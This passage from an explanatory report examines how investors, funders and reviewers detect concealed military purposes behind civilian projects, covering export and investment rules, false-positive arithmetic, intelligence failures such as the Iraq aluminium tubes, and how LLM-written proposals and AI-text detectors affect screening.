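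Nisli explains that private companies raising money from wealthy or professional investors can usually avoid registering with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which does not routinely review their fundraising materials in advance. If no investor or insider complains, a fraud may go unnoticed for some time. A military purpose could stay hidden even longer, since investors who are making money have little reason to complain.

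### What US law expects an investor to ask

The US outbound investment rule, which took effect in January 2025, requires some investors to consider military use. It restricts American investment in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on certain semiconductors, quantum technologies and AI systems. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* explains that the rule bans some deals and requires investors to report others to the Treasury after closing. One ban covers companies developing AI systems they intend for military use.

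The rule applies to what an investor knows or has reason to know. An investor who fails to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" before the deal risks being treated as if it had known. The Treasury considers what the investor asked, what contractual promises it obtained, what public and non-public information it looked for, and whether it ignored warning signs. The standard is similar to the one for exporters. If the drone start-up were Chinese and its navigation software used AI, an American fund could not safely assume that the drones were for wind farms just because nobody had mentioned a military use.

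Most of the rule's sections are definitions, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), so a fund may need a lawyer to find out whether a deal is covered. Having a foreign customer does not by itself bring a company under the rule, so a European start-up with no relevant Chinese ownership or investments could secretly supply the Chinese army and still fall outside it.

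Congress gave the programme its own statute, the COINS Act, in December 2025. The act will extend the restrictions to more technologies and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela only while it is under the Maduro regime, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write the new regulations, and the existing ones apply until then, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*.

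The Treasury may have few people to enforce its outbound investment rules. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new staff. Investors and their lawyers will probably still do much of the checking.

### When the investor has the cover story

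Sometimes the start-up is honest and the investor is hiding something. A foreign military body might invest through an ordinary-looking fund to get a company's designs or influence its plans.

Governments screen some foreign investments. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign takeovers of American companies. It can also review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology if the investor would get a board seat or access to non-public technical information. Filing with the committee is often voluntary, but some critical-technology deals must be filed before they close.

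In the UK, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to get government approval before taking more than 25% of a company that does certain work in sensitive fields such as AI or quantum technology. A deal that closes without this approval is void. Ministers can also examine smaller stakes that give the investor material influence over the company.

Both systems mainly examine the investor, so they might not reveal that the drone start-up's customer was an army. A small stake with no special rights may also escape review, although the investor could still learn something useful from the founders.

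*Safeguarding Our Innovation*, a 2024 bulletin for start-ups from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center and partner agencies, warns that foreign actors may hide behind intermediaries or complicated ownership and request sensitive information before investing. Britain's National Protective Security Authority offers similar advice under the name *Secure Innovation*.

The request for information matters because a hostile investor may not need to complete the deal. If the start-up opens its whole data room at the first meeting, the investor can copy the designs and withdraw. A start-up can share its accounts first and hold back detailed designs until it knows whose money the fund is investing. A fund may have an innocent reason for not saying, since many promise their own investors confidentiality. But if it shows little interest in the price and a lot in the source code, the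 founders have good reason to press for an answer, though they may find this difficult if they are short of money.

### Promises by private funders of biology

Philanthropies and investors fund a growing share of biological research, often with few or no safeguards against misuse, according to the *International Bio Funders Compact*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, launched the compact with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

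Funders who sign NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) commit to reviewing the safety and security of proposals before funding them, and later assessing whether the researchers are following good practice. They also commit to writing a plan for doing this, putting a person or team in charge, and sharing what they learn with other funders. The compact includes examples of practical steps, but each organisation can fit its plan to its own mission and needs.

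The five commitments do not require a funder to reject a dangerous project or to investigate whom an applicant really serves. NTI has since published guidance for reviewing proposals that covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders on Assessing Biosafety and Biosecurity*. Like the US policy on dual-use research, the guidance will help most when the applicant has described the experiment honestly.

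The only signatories listed on NTI's page are CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. NTI reports that several larger or better-known organisations, including the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and Open Philanthropy, joined them at a forum in October 2024, but they are not on the list.

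## How often do these checks accuse innocent projects?

Funders that review every proposal for possible misuse, and sellers that query every odd order, will mostly be questioning honest people. Nobody knows the exact proportion, because nobody knows how many concealed military projects exist. But if such projects are rare, even a fairly accurate check can produce far more false alarms than real finds.

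### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications and 10 of them hide a military purpose. The base rate, which is the share of applications that hide such a purpose, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that the agency's check catches 90% of the concealed projects and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

The check will flag 9 of the 10 concealed projects and about 500 of the 9,990 honest ones. The flagged honest projects are false positives, so fewer than 2% of the flags are right. If each flag takes one working day to look into, one reviewer would need more than two years to get through them all and find the nine concealed projects.

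The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, c is the share of concealed projects that the check catches, and f is the share of honest projects that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If 100 of the 10,000 applications hid a military purpose, about 15% of the same check's flags would be correct.

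Suppose the agency runs a second check on every project the first one flagged. This check catches 80% of concealed projects and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If the two checks' errors are independent, about 7 concealed and 10 honest projects remain flagged, so 42% of the flags are correct. The agency now misses three of the ten concealed projects instead of one, but it clears about 490 honest projects that the first check flagged.

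That improvement depends on the two checks being independent. If the first check flags a chemist because a database misidentifies her as a military engineer of the same name, a second reviewer who consults the same database will probably repeat the error.

| Checks made | Concealed projects flagged | Honest projects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
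| A second, independent check | 7 | 10 | 42% |
| A second check that repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 7 | 59 | 11% |
| A second check that uses the same documents and always agrees with the first | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

Even a small overlap removes most of the gain. In the next three cases, officials disbelieved an innocent explanation partly because they overestimated how much independent evidence they had.

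### The Al-Shifa factory

On 20 August 1998, US Navy ships fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa 13 days earlier. The CIA had reported that a soil sample from near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, and other intelligence linked the factory to Osama bin Laden's money. According to The Independent, a US official also said that Sudanese soldiers patrolled the factory and that there was no sign it sold commercial products.

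White House counterterrorism staff wrote that bin Laden almost certainly had access to VX made in Sudan. Senior State Department officials thought they had independently reached a similar conclusion, but the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, found that both groups were probably relying on the same report. Mary McCarthy, a senior White House official, initially warned that the government needed much better intelligence on the factory before considering any action.

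Sudan let journalists into the ruins and asked for a UN investigation. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States opposed the investigation and refused to let an independent laboratory analyse its soil sample. Democracy Now!'s *Empta* reports that US officials had described EMPTA as unique to VX production, but a spokesperson for the international chemical weapons watchdog said it had legitimate commercial uses.

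The factory's owner commissioned his own tests, and *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that European laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product. In trials with Sudanese soil, less than 2% of added EMPTA was recoverable after five days, but the breakdown product probably lasts for years. Its absence is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody had spilled much EMPTA where the testers looked. However, the owner had an obvious interest in the result, and the testers did not have the CIA's sample.

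The 9/11 Commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, though President Clinton and several of his advisers still told the Commission that they had been right. The New York Review of Books describes later trial testimony that partly supports the claim that al-Qaeda was involved in chemical weapons work in Khartoum, but that work may have been at a different site. The accusation against Al-Shifa therefore remains unproven, but it has not been shown to be a false positive.

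### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy a very large number of high-strength aluminium tubes. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets, but most US intelligence agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Both uses were military, so the dispute was about which weapon the tubes were for. In October 2002 a joint estimate called them "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. The agencies were wrong, and the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from a presidential inquiry into these errors, explains how it happened.

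The CIA's analysts knew the tubes could be used in centrifuges. They also thought the material, the precise specifications and the price were excessive for rockets, and the US Army's experts on conventional weapons agreed. But those experts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, which used tubes of the same size and material. Iraq had declared those rocket tubes to inspectors in 1996, and the US Energy Department had described them in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

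The price was not unusual either. Iraq was paying up to $17.50 a tube, and an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise version. The quantity also made a nuclear purpose less likely. The order would have supplied roughly ten times as many centrifuges as Iraq needed to make material for one weapon a year, and no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many. A similar calculation had shown that Iraq's growth media were not for hospitals, but this one supported Iraq's explanation.

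The joint estimate adopted the centrifuge explanation by majority vote among roughly ten agencies, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), but the agencies kept arguing about the tubes until the invasion. A vote like this can make a shared mistake look like broad agreement. The Army experts' error, for example, had made the CIA more confident. The Energy Department's analysts got the tubes right but were effectively shut out, according to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*. Their department still endorsed the wider claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of its analysts told the WMD Commission that the department had not wanted to deny that claim publicly before the war.

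CIA and Army analysts also called the rocket explanation a cover story. The commission objected that their theory had become almost impossible to disprove, because they treated evidence against it as a sign of Iraqi deception. An honest applicant cannot satisfy a reviewer who reasons this way.

Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges and concluded that rockets were the best explanation. Shortly before the war, Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets, so it is unclear why it wanted such precise ones from abroad. The investigators attributed the demand for precision largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

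### The trailers in northern Iraq

In April and May 2003, coalition forces took possession of two trailers fitted with tanks, pipes and compressors. Iraqi officials said the trailers made hydrogen for the artillery's weather balloons. On 28 May the CIA's *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003), written with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), called hydrogen a "plausible cover story" and concluded that the trailers were for making biological weapons.

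The main evidence was that the trailers resembled descriptions by an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who said he had run a similar plant. The CIA thought the differences were probably design improvements. Initial tests found none of five standard biological agents, but the CIA said it had expected this because Iraq had probably cleaned the equipment. It also argued that Iraq should have declared the trailers to the UN but had not.

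The Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq and reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Bulk BW Agents* finds that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen, and that they lacked basic features needed for growing microbes. The company that made them had listed a hydrogen production station in its December 2002 declaration to UN inspectors, months before anyone found the trailers. By contrast, Iraq offered its pesticide story about Salman Pak only after inspectors had asked about the equipment.

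The company's other records were also convincing. In one, it asked for more time because a vessel had arrived late, which matched the unfinished state of one trailer. The artillery units had complained that the system was too bulky and not rugged enough, and someone inventing a customer would be less likely to make up such complaints.

Curveball turned out to be a fabricator. The DIA had circulated almost 100 reports from him without checking his reliability, and the WMD Commission warns that frequent reports can look like confirmation even when they all come from one person. Three other sources seemed to support him. One later withdrew his account. American officials had already identified another as a fabricator but had not recalled his report, so the October 2002 estimate still relied on it. Images of one supposed site showed a wall blocking the route that Curveball said the trailers took.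 Analysts speculated that the wall was temporary and meant to deceive them, but the Survey Group later found solid walls about two metres high.

Nine American and British specialists rejected the weapons explanation in a report sent to Washington on 27 May, the day before the CIA published its paper, according to CBS News's summary of a Washington Post investigation. The Spokesman-Review reported that the DIA denied ignoring or suppressing their findings. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Divide* (2003) describes how DIA engineers also judged hydrogen to be the most likely purpose in June. The remaining dispute is mainly about how officials handled this advice.

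US intelligence had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War, and the WMD Commission found that analysts were anxious not to be fooled again. Iraq had lied for years, including about Al Hakam. That record was a good reason to check Iraq's explanations carefully, but it was very weak evidence about whether a particular tube or trailer was for a banned weapon.

These three cases do not provide an error rate. They are well known because the accusations led to a missile strike or helped to justify a war, and official inquiries later examined the evidence. An engineer who wrongly loses a grant or an order may never learn why, so mistakes of that kind may go unrecorded.

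### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter economic espionage and other threats linked to China. Many of its university cases were about undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding and included no charge of passing on secrets.

Several prosecutions of researchers ended without convictions. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later because they no longer thought they could prove it. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, faced charges of hiding a post at a Chinese university while working on NASA grants. After the jury failed to agree, a judge acquitted him in September 2021, finding that prosecutors had not shown that he intended to defraud NASA. In July 2021 prosecutors also dropped visa-fraud cases against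 five researchers accused of concealing ties to the Chinese military, though the dismissals do not establish whether those ties existed.

Other cases succeeded. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his links to a Chinese recruitment programme and of tax offences.

That month, MIT Technology Review published a count of 77 cases under the initiative. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, but the rest were not necessarily innocent, since some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. This does not prove bias, because the initiative was about China, but it does mean that any mistakes would mostly harm people of Chinese heritage.

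The prosecutions also frightened many researchers who were never charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 US-based academics of Chinese descent and reported in 2023 that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who were already worried may have been more likely to respond, and many who think about leaving will stay. When the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, it said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under that name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

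### Are false alarms worth the cost?

Critics of these checks argue that reviewers use nationality and affiliation as substitutes for conduct, and that this drives researchers away. The survey partly supports the second claim. The cases of the tubes and trailers support a broader version of the first, because analysts relied too heavily on Iraq's reputation. Affiliation is still relevant, since checking it could have caught the scientists in Joske's study who named nonexistent institutions, and giving a false affiliation is a form of conduct, unlike having a particular nationality.

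Defenders of these checks reply that missing a real weapons project does far more harm than questioning an innocent applicant. In the worked example, the first check wrongly flags about 55 honest projects for every concealed one. Refusing every project it flags would make sense only if missing a concealed project did more than 55 times as much harm as refusing an honest one. After the independent second check, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times. Asking a question does much less harm than refusing an application, so even a weak flag may justify asking.

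Sandy Berger, the national security adviser in 1998, made a similar argument about Al-Shifa. He told the 9/11 Commission that he had considered what would happen if the United States spared the factory and someone used nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. A 2002 defence of the strike in The New York Review of Books also stressed the need to pre-empt a possible attack. The danger would have been enormous, but the same reasoning could justify bombing almost any chemical plant unless officials also ask how likely the threat is and whether they have time to find out more, a problem McCarthy had raised.

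Defenders also say, plausibly, that clear criteria based on conduct reduce the harm to innocent people. Recent research-security rules have moved in this direction by listing specific acts and ties. But Hu was charged with a specific act, and the case still failed. An omission from a form is good evidence of deceit only if the form clearly asked for the information and the applicant understood that.

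### Safeguards for people who are flagged

Reviewers can limit the damage from false alarms by matching their response to the strength of the evidence. One possible scale is:

| What the reviewer has | Suitable response | Likely cost to an innocent applicant |
|---|---|---|
| One flag from a routine check | Ask a specific question | A few hours |
| An answer that conflicts with other records | Consult an outside source and pause the sensitive part of the project | Some delay |
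| Two unexplained findings from separate sources | Impose conditions or refuse, with reasons and a chance to appeal | A lost grant or sale |
| Evidence of a deliberate false statement | Refer the case to investigators | Possibly a career |

Before doing more than asking a question, the reviewer should trace each finding to its original source. Two database entries copied from the same press article count as one finding.

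Applicants also need a right to reply, so they have to know what the concern is. An innocent scientist can't answer "We have security concerns," but if she is told "This 2021 paper lists you at a naval institute," she can explain that the author is someone else with the same name. The risk is that a dishonest applicant can use such details to adjust the story, as Iraq did once it knew that inspectors were adding up its growth media. Reviewers can reduce this risk by withholding how they learned of the problem and by checking the reply against records made before they asked.

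It also helps to write down in advance what answer would resolve the concern. If the CIA had agreed that a match between Iraq's aluminum tubes and its declared rockets would count strongly against the centrifuge theory, it would have had a reason to look up the rockets' dimensions. Someone who did not raise the flag should then judge the reply, and any specialist who disagrees should be able to record their dissent in the file.

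Agencies that share their findings need to share corrections too. The US Defense Department's shared repository of risk reviews could spare applicants repeated questions about a concern they have already resolved. But if one office clears a scientist and the repository keeps only the original flag, every other office will start its review with the same mistaken concern.

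## What do reviewers lose when AI writes the proposal?

Reviewers have usually taken a detailed, well-informed proposal as some evidence that the applicant knows the field and intends to do the work. That made sense when such a proposal took days or weeks to write. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, can now draft one for anyone in minutes. Researchers have measured how this affects hiring, start-up investing, university admissions and research grants. None of their studies covered concealed military work, so applying the results to cover stories involves some guesswork.

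### How a costly signal works

A costly signal is evidence that is useful because an unqualified or dishonest applicant would find it hard to produce. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, using education as his main example. An employer can learn something from a difficult degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would find it too much effort.

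Suppose a funder invites proposals for a sensor that maps groundwater. A hydrologist needs three days to write a strong proposal, one that deals sensibly with the local rock and the existing wells. A pretender who really wants to build a navigation sensor for missiles knows no hydrology and would need six weeks of reading to write one as good. Suppose, then, that 80% of genuine applicants submit a strong proposal but only 20% of pretenders do. The reviewer can update the odds like this:

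odds that the applicant is genuine, after reading a strong proposal = odds before reading × (g ÷ p)

Here g is the share of genuine applicants who submit a strong proposal, and p is the share of pretenders who do. If one applicant in 100 is a pretender, the odds that an applicant is genuine are 99 to 1 before the reviewer reads the proposal. If g is four times p, a strong proposal raises those odds to 396 to 1.

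Now suppose everyone has an LLM, and 95% of genuine applicants and 90% of pretenders submit strong proposals. A strong proposal raises the odds only to about 105 to 1, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from it. Only 10% of pretenders now give the reviewer some reason for doubt, down from 80% without an LLM.

Reviewers could never use proposal quality to detect a hydrologist who secretly worked for an army, because that person could always write a strong proposal. Many of the Chinese military scientists in Joske's study were also real specialists. LLMs make the most difference for applicants who don't know the civilian field they claim to work in.

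### Evidence from a freelance marketplace

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They used an LLM to score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the job's details and understood its goal.

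Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers paid more for tailored proposals. A proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored, a typical difference, helped a worker as much as cutting their bid by about $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. By spring and summer 2024, the same difference was worth only about $15.

Employers had apparently been using tailoring as a sign of effort. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, and they were also more likely to complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the website's AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take less time to write. After LLMs spread, tailoring also stopped predicting whether a hired worker would do the job well.

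Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before LLMs and simulated what would happen if written applications no longer signalled ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, because tailoring lost much, but not all, of its value in the real market. Part of the simulated effect came from price competition, because able workers tended to charge more. Grant applicants rarely compete on price, so an agency shouldn't expect the same percentages.

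In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied what employers on the same website did when it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. Their data cover eight months and 5.8 million bids on 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a worker's letter matched those in the job post.

After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a callback (a private message from the employer) weakened by 52%. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so the tool may not be the only cause. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and the link weakened by 36% even for letters written without it. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, but others probably wrote their own letters and got less credit for the effort.

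Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than newcomers. Employers could also turn to other evidence, and gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, when choosing whom to contact. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or job completion. This is consistent with the simulation, in which the number of hires barely changed but different people got the jobs.

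A grant agency or an investor might rely more on an applicant's track record. This would make it harder for honest newcomers to get funding, and would favour a front company that has served real customers for years.

### Can evaluators still tell who knows the subject?

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) comes closest to testing whether fluent writing hides a lack of expertise. According to Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, more than 1,100 job candidates and entrepreneurs each produced two submissions in their own field and two outside it, using ChatGPT for one of each pair. More than 800 evaluators, including experienced hiring managers and investors, then judged the submissions.

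The journal abstract of *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports that evaluators' accuracy fell by 4% to 9% when writers had access to ChatGPT. This loss is modest, but models have improved since the experiment and may now supply more convincing specialist detail. ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate when the writers came from countries where English is not the main language, probably because some evaluators had mistaken poor English for poor knowledge. Reviewers who treated clumsy English as a warning sign may therefore lose very little when it disappears, and honest foreign applicants may get a fairer reading.

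Fluent AI writing does not always help the applicant. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The programme banned AI writing, but in 2025 a commercial detector flagged 56% of applicants as having submitted at least one mainly AI-written essay. AI improved the essays, but in the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds a typical applicant who used it had about a 3.5 percentage point lower chance of admission than a comparable applicant who did not.

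Shown one AI essay and one human essay, admissions staff would have picked the AI one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, but their suspicion was about who wrote the text. The detector flagged 69% of international applicants in 2025 and 39% of domestic ones. Reviewers who marked down AI writing as a precaution against foreign military interests would mostly penalise honest foreign applicants.

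### AI in research grant proposals

Failed proposals are normally confidential, which makes it hard to study what applicants submit. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the proposals that two large American universities sent to two agencies for projects starting between 2021 and 2025. About 1,600 went to NSF and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The paper also uses the public summaries of about 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards.

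They estimated AI use from word frequencies. They counted how often words appeared in summaries from 2021, before ChatGPT, then had an LLM rewrite those summaries and counted again. If a later summary contained many of the words the LLM favoured, they estimated that an LLM had changed a larger share of its sentences. Estimated AI use rose sharply from 2023. Many summaries showed almost none, and another large group clustered around 10% to 15% of sentences.

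Qian and colleagues then measured how distinctive each project was, meaning how much its summary differed from those the same agency had funded the year before. If 100 awards from one agency and year were ranked from most conventional to most distinctive, an NSF award with high AI use would be about 5 places closer to the conventional end than one with low AI use. For NIH, the gap was about 4 places. The researchers compared only projects by the same scientist, so the gap does not simply reflect differences between scientists who like AI and those who don't.

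The wording alone does not seem to explain the gap either. When the researchers had an LLM rewrite the 2021 summaries, the new versions were about as distinctive as the originals. This suggests that the projects themselves were more conventional.

At NIH, proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low AI use. At NSF, there was no detectable link. All these results are correlations. Scientists may use AI more for safe, routine projects that NIH would have funded anyway. The data also come from only two universities, which cannot represent the whole country.

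Word counts may also become a less reliable measure of AI use. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted 68 words and short phrases typical of LLMs in 221,425 summaries of funded grants from late 2017 to mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, the rate of these words rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. In 2026 the rate was still climbing at NIH but had fallen well below its peak at NSF and UKRI. Researchers may be using AI less, newer models may use fewer of these words, or writers may have learned to remove them. Naser cannot tell which, and warns against treating such words as a stable measure for policy.

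If AI makes proposals more like recently funded work, it could also make concealed projects less noticeable. A reviewer who has approved a dozen groundwater sensors may examine the next one less closely. This is a guess that none of these studies tested, and the opposite is possible, since familiarity with similar designs may help a reviewer spot an odd feature. An agency could test this by putting the same mismatch, such as a groundwater sensor designed for a fast-moving vehicle, in a conventional proposal and an unusual one, then counting how many reviewers notice it in each.

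### Why AI-text detectors do not detect deception

Commercial detectors have become good at recognising plain AI text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested versions of three detectors available in June 2026 on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT and on AI passages written either from a simple prompt or in imitation of a particular author. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the same detectors on 642 published research abstracts and on AI rewrites of those abstracts.

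| Text | Share flagged as AI | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Human passages from before ChatGPT | 0–4% | Epoch AI |
| AI text from a simple prompt | 99–100% | Epoch AI |
| AI text imitating a scientist's style | 71–76% | Epoch AI |
| Published abstracts from 2013–2015 | 0% | Karr and colleagues |
| Published abstracts from 2023–2025 | 9–15% | Karr and colleagues |
| Published abstracts that an AI had reworded | 38–80% | Karr and colleagues |
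| AI text after software had disguised it | About 4% or less | Karr and colleagues |

The flags on recent abstracts may be correct, because some of the scientists who wrote them probably used AI. The detectors were much more likely to flag an abstract that an AI had reworded than AI text that someone had deliberately disguised. An honest scientist who asks an LLM to improve her English may therefore be more likely to be flagged than someone who tries to fool the detector.

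How often human writing is mistaken for AI writing also depends heavily on the detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, reports that open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. The three commercial tools in the same study wrongly flagged less than 1%, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school.

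Even a perfect detector would show only whether an applicant used AI to write the proposal. Suppose that at the invented agency, where 10 of 10,000 applications conceal a military purpose, half the honest applicants and nine of the ten dishonest ones use AI. The detector would flag 9 concealed projects and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 0.2% of its flags would point to a concealed project. If dishonest applicants used AI no more often than honest ones, a flagged application would be no more likely than any other to conceal a military purpose.

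An AI-text detector would also pass a false proposal written by a person, and people wrote all the cover stories in Iraq's declarations. Karr and colleagues recommend treating a flag as weak evidence and looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation of the work. These help show whether an applicant understands the project, but a scientist with a hidden sponsor may understand it well.

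### NIH's rules on AI-written applications

NIH has some of the more explicit rules on AI writing. From 25 September 2025, it will not consider applications that AI has "substantially developed", in whole or in any section (NIH, 2025). The policy sets no threshold for how much AI writing counts as substantial. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct review and suspend or end the grant.

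Applicants may still use AI for limited help. NIH (2026) lists editing and polishing text among acceptable uses, subject to the policies of institutions, journals and funders, and encourages applicants to describe how they used AI. Peer reviewers may not use generative AI to write their critiques.

NIH says it uses detection technology to enforce the policy, which could wrongly flag applicants who follow it. The policy allows polishing, but the detectors that Karr and colleagues tested flagged many abstracts that an AI had only reworded. Universities also rely on applicants' word. The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires lead scientists to certify that the ideas are their own and that AI did not substantially develop the application.

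The policy is meant to protect originality and fairness. A scientist hiding a military purpose could comply fully by writing up an original idea without AI. The NIH proposals that Qian and colleagues studied were for projects starting by 2025, so almost all predate the policy and cannot show whether it has changed what gets funded.

### More applications and less time to read them

The same policy limits each lead scientist to six applications a year, with a few exceptions. NIH had found evidence that AI tools let some scientists submit more than 40 in a single round. But according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, so the limit could not have reduced the total number of applications by much.

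In September 2026, NIH had a record of more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 round, and the deadlines for small businesses had not yet passed. The previous record was 33,640, for the May 2026 round. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) says most review committees will discuss 30% to 35% of applications instead of the usual half or so. For 35,000 applications, that would mean roughly 5,000 to 7,000 fewer discussions.

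NIH does not attribute the increase to AI, and there are other likely causes. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) describes a fall in the number of awards in both fiscal years 2025 and 2026, along with delays and a government shutdown. Scientists who fail to get a grant often apply again.

Whatever its cause, the shortage of time could make concealed purposes harder to notice. Three reviewers still write a critique of each application, but NIH will consider applications in the middle third for funding without any committee discussion. If one reviewer is unsure why a project needs a particular instrument, a colleague might recognise its military use during a discussion. A hurried reviewer will probably also skip comparing the project's design with its stated purpose.

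Employers on Freelancer.com faced a similar problem. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT's release. The number that employers seriously considered rose from about 12 to 17, which was a smaller share of the total.

Some funders may let AI screen applications first. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that in one call, AI rejected half of the applications from cybersecurity researchers before any person saw them. This leaves reviewers more time for the other half, but a system that screens for scientific merit won't necessarily detect a concealed sponsor, and it may give a well-designed military project a high score.

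### Was the paperwork already cheap to fake?

Reviewers have arguably lost very little. GAO's bogus company fooled sellers, and Iraq "recreated" hospital records, years before LLMs existed. A state can also have a real scientist write a convincing proposal. On this view, reviewers were already wrong to trust a good proposal, and AI has only made this more obvious.

The opposing argument is that reviewers could once use specialist detail to spot people who were pretending. The BIS red flag about buyers who do not know how a product performs is useful only if some dishonest buyers are ignorant. Cowgill and colleagues' results support this argument, because evaluators judged expertise less accurately when the writers had ChatGPT. The Freelancer.com data also show that a signal need not take much effort to be useful. Before LLMs, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading a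 job post and writing a proposal, yet employers could still learn from the proposal.

Each argument is right about different reviewers. The sellers in GAO's test asked for no specialist writing, so an LLM would have added little. Grant panels and technical investors read many pages closely, so they lose more when AI writes the proposal. AI also helps some applicants more than others. A broker who buys equipment for an army and knows nothing about groundwater can now send a proposal that reads like a hydrologist's, and can answer follow-up questions by email in the same style. A military physicist gains less, except perhaps in describing a civilian use that she has never worked on.

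AI also makes repeated attempts easier. A dishonest applicant who once needed six weeks to tailor a proposal might have approached only one funder, and a refusal would have wasted all that work. With an LLM, the same person can send different proposals to 20 funders in a week and needs only one to accept. If each funder independently had a 90% chance of spotting the problem, the chance that all 20 would spot it would be about 12%. Funders that compared applications might notice the same applicant describing 20 different projects, unless the applicant had also used AI to fabricate different people and records for each one.

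## Can AI fabricate the rest of a front, and can it help expose one?

North Korea already places thousands of state-controlled workers in remote jobs at Western companies under false identities, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public warning from October. The North Korean government takes an estimated 85% to 90% of their earnings, and the scheme helps pay for nuclear weapons and other military programmes.

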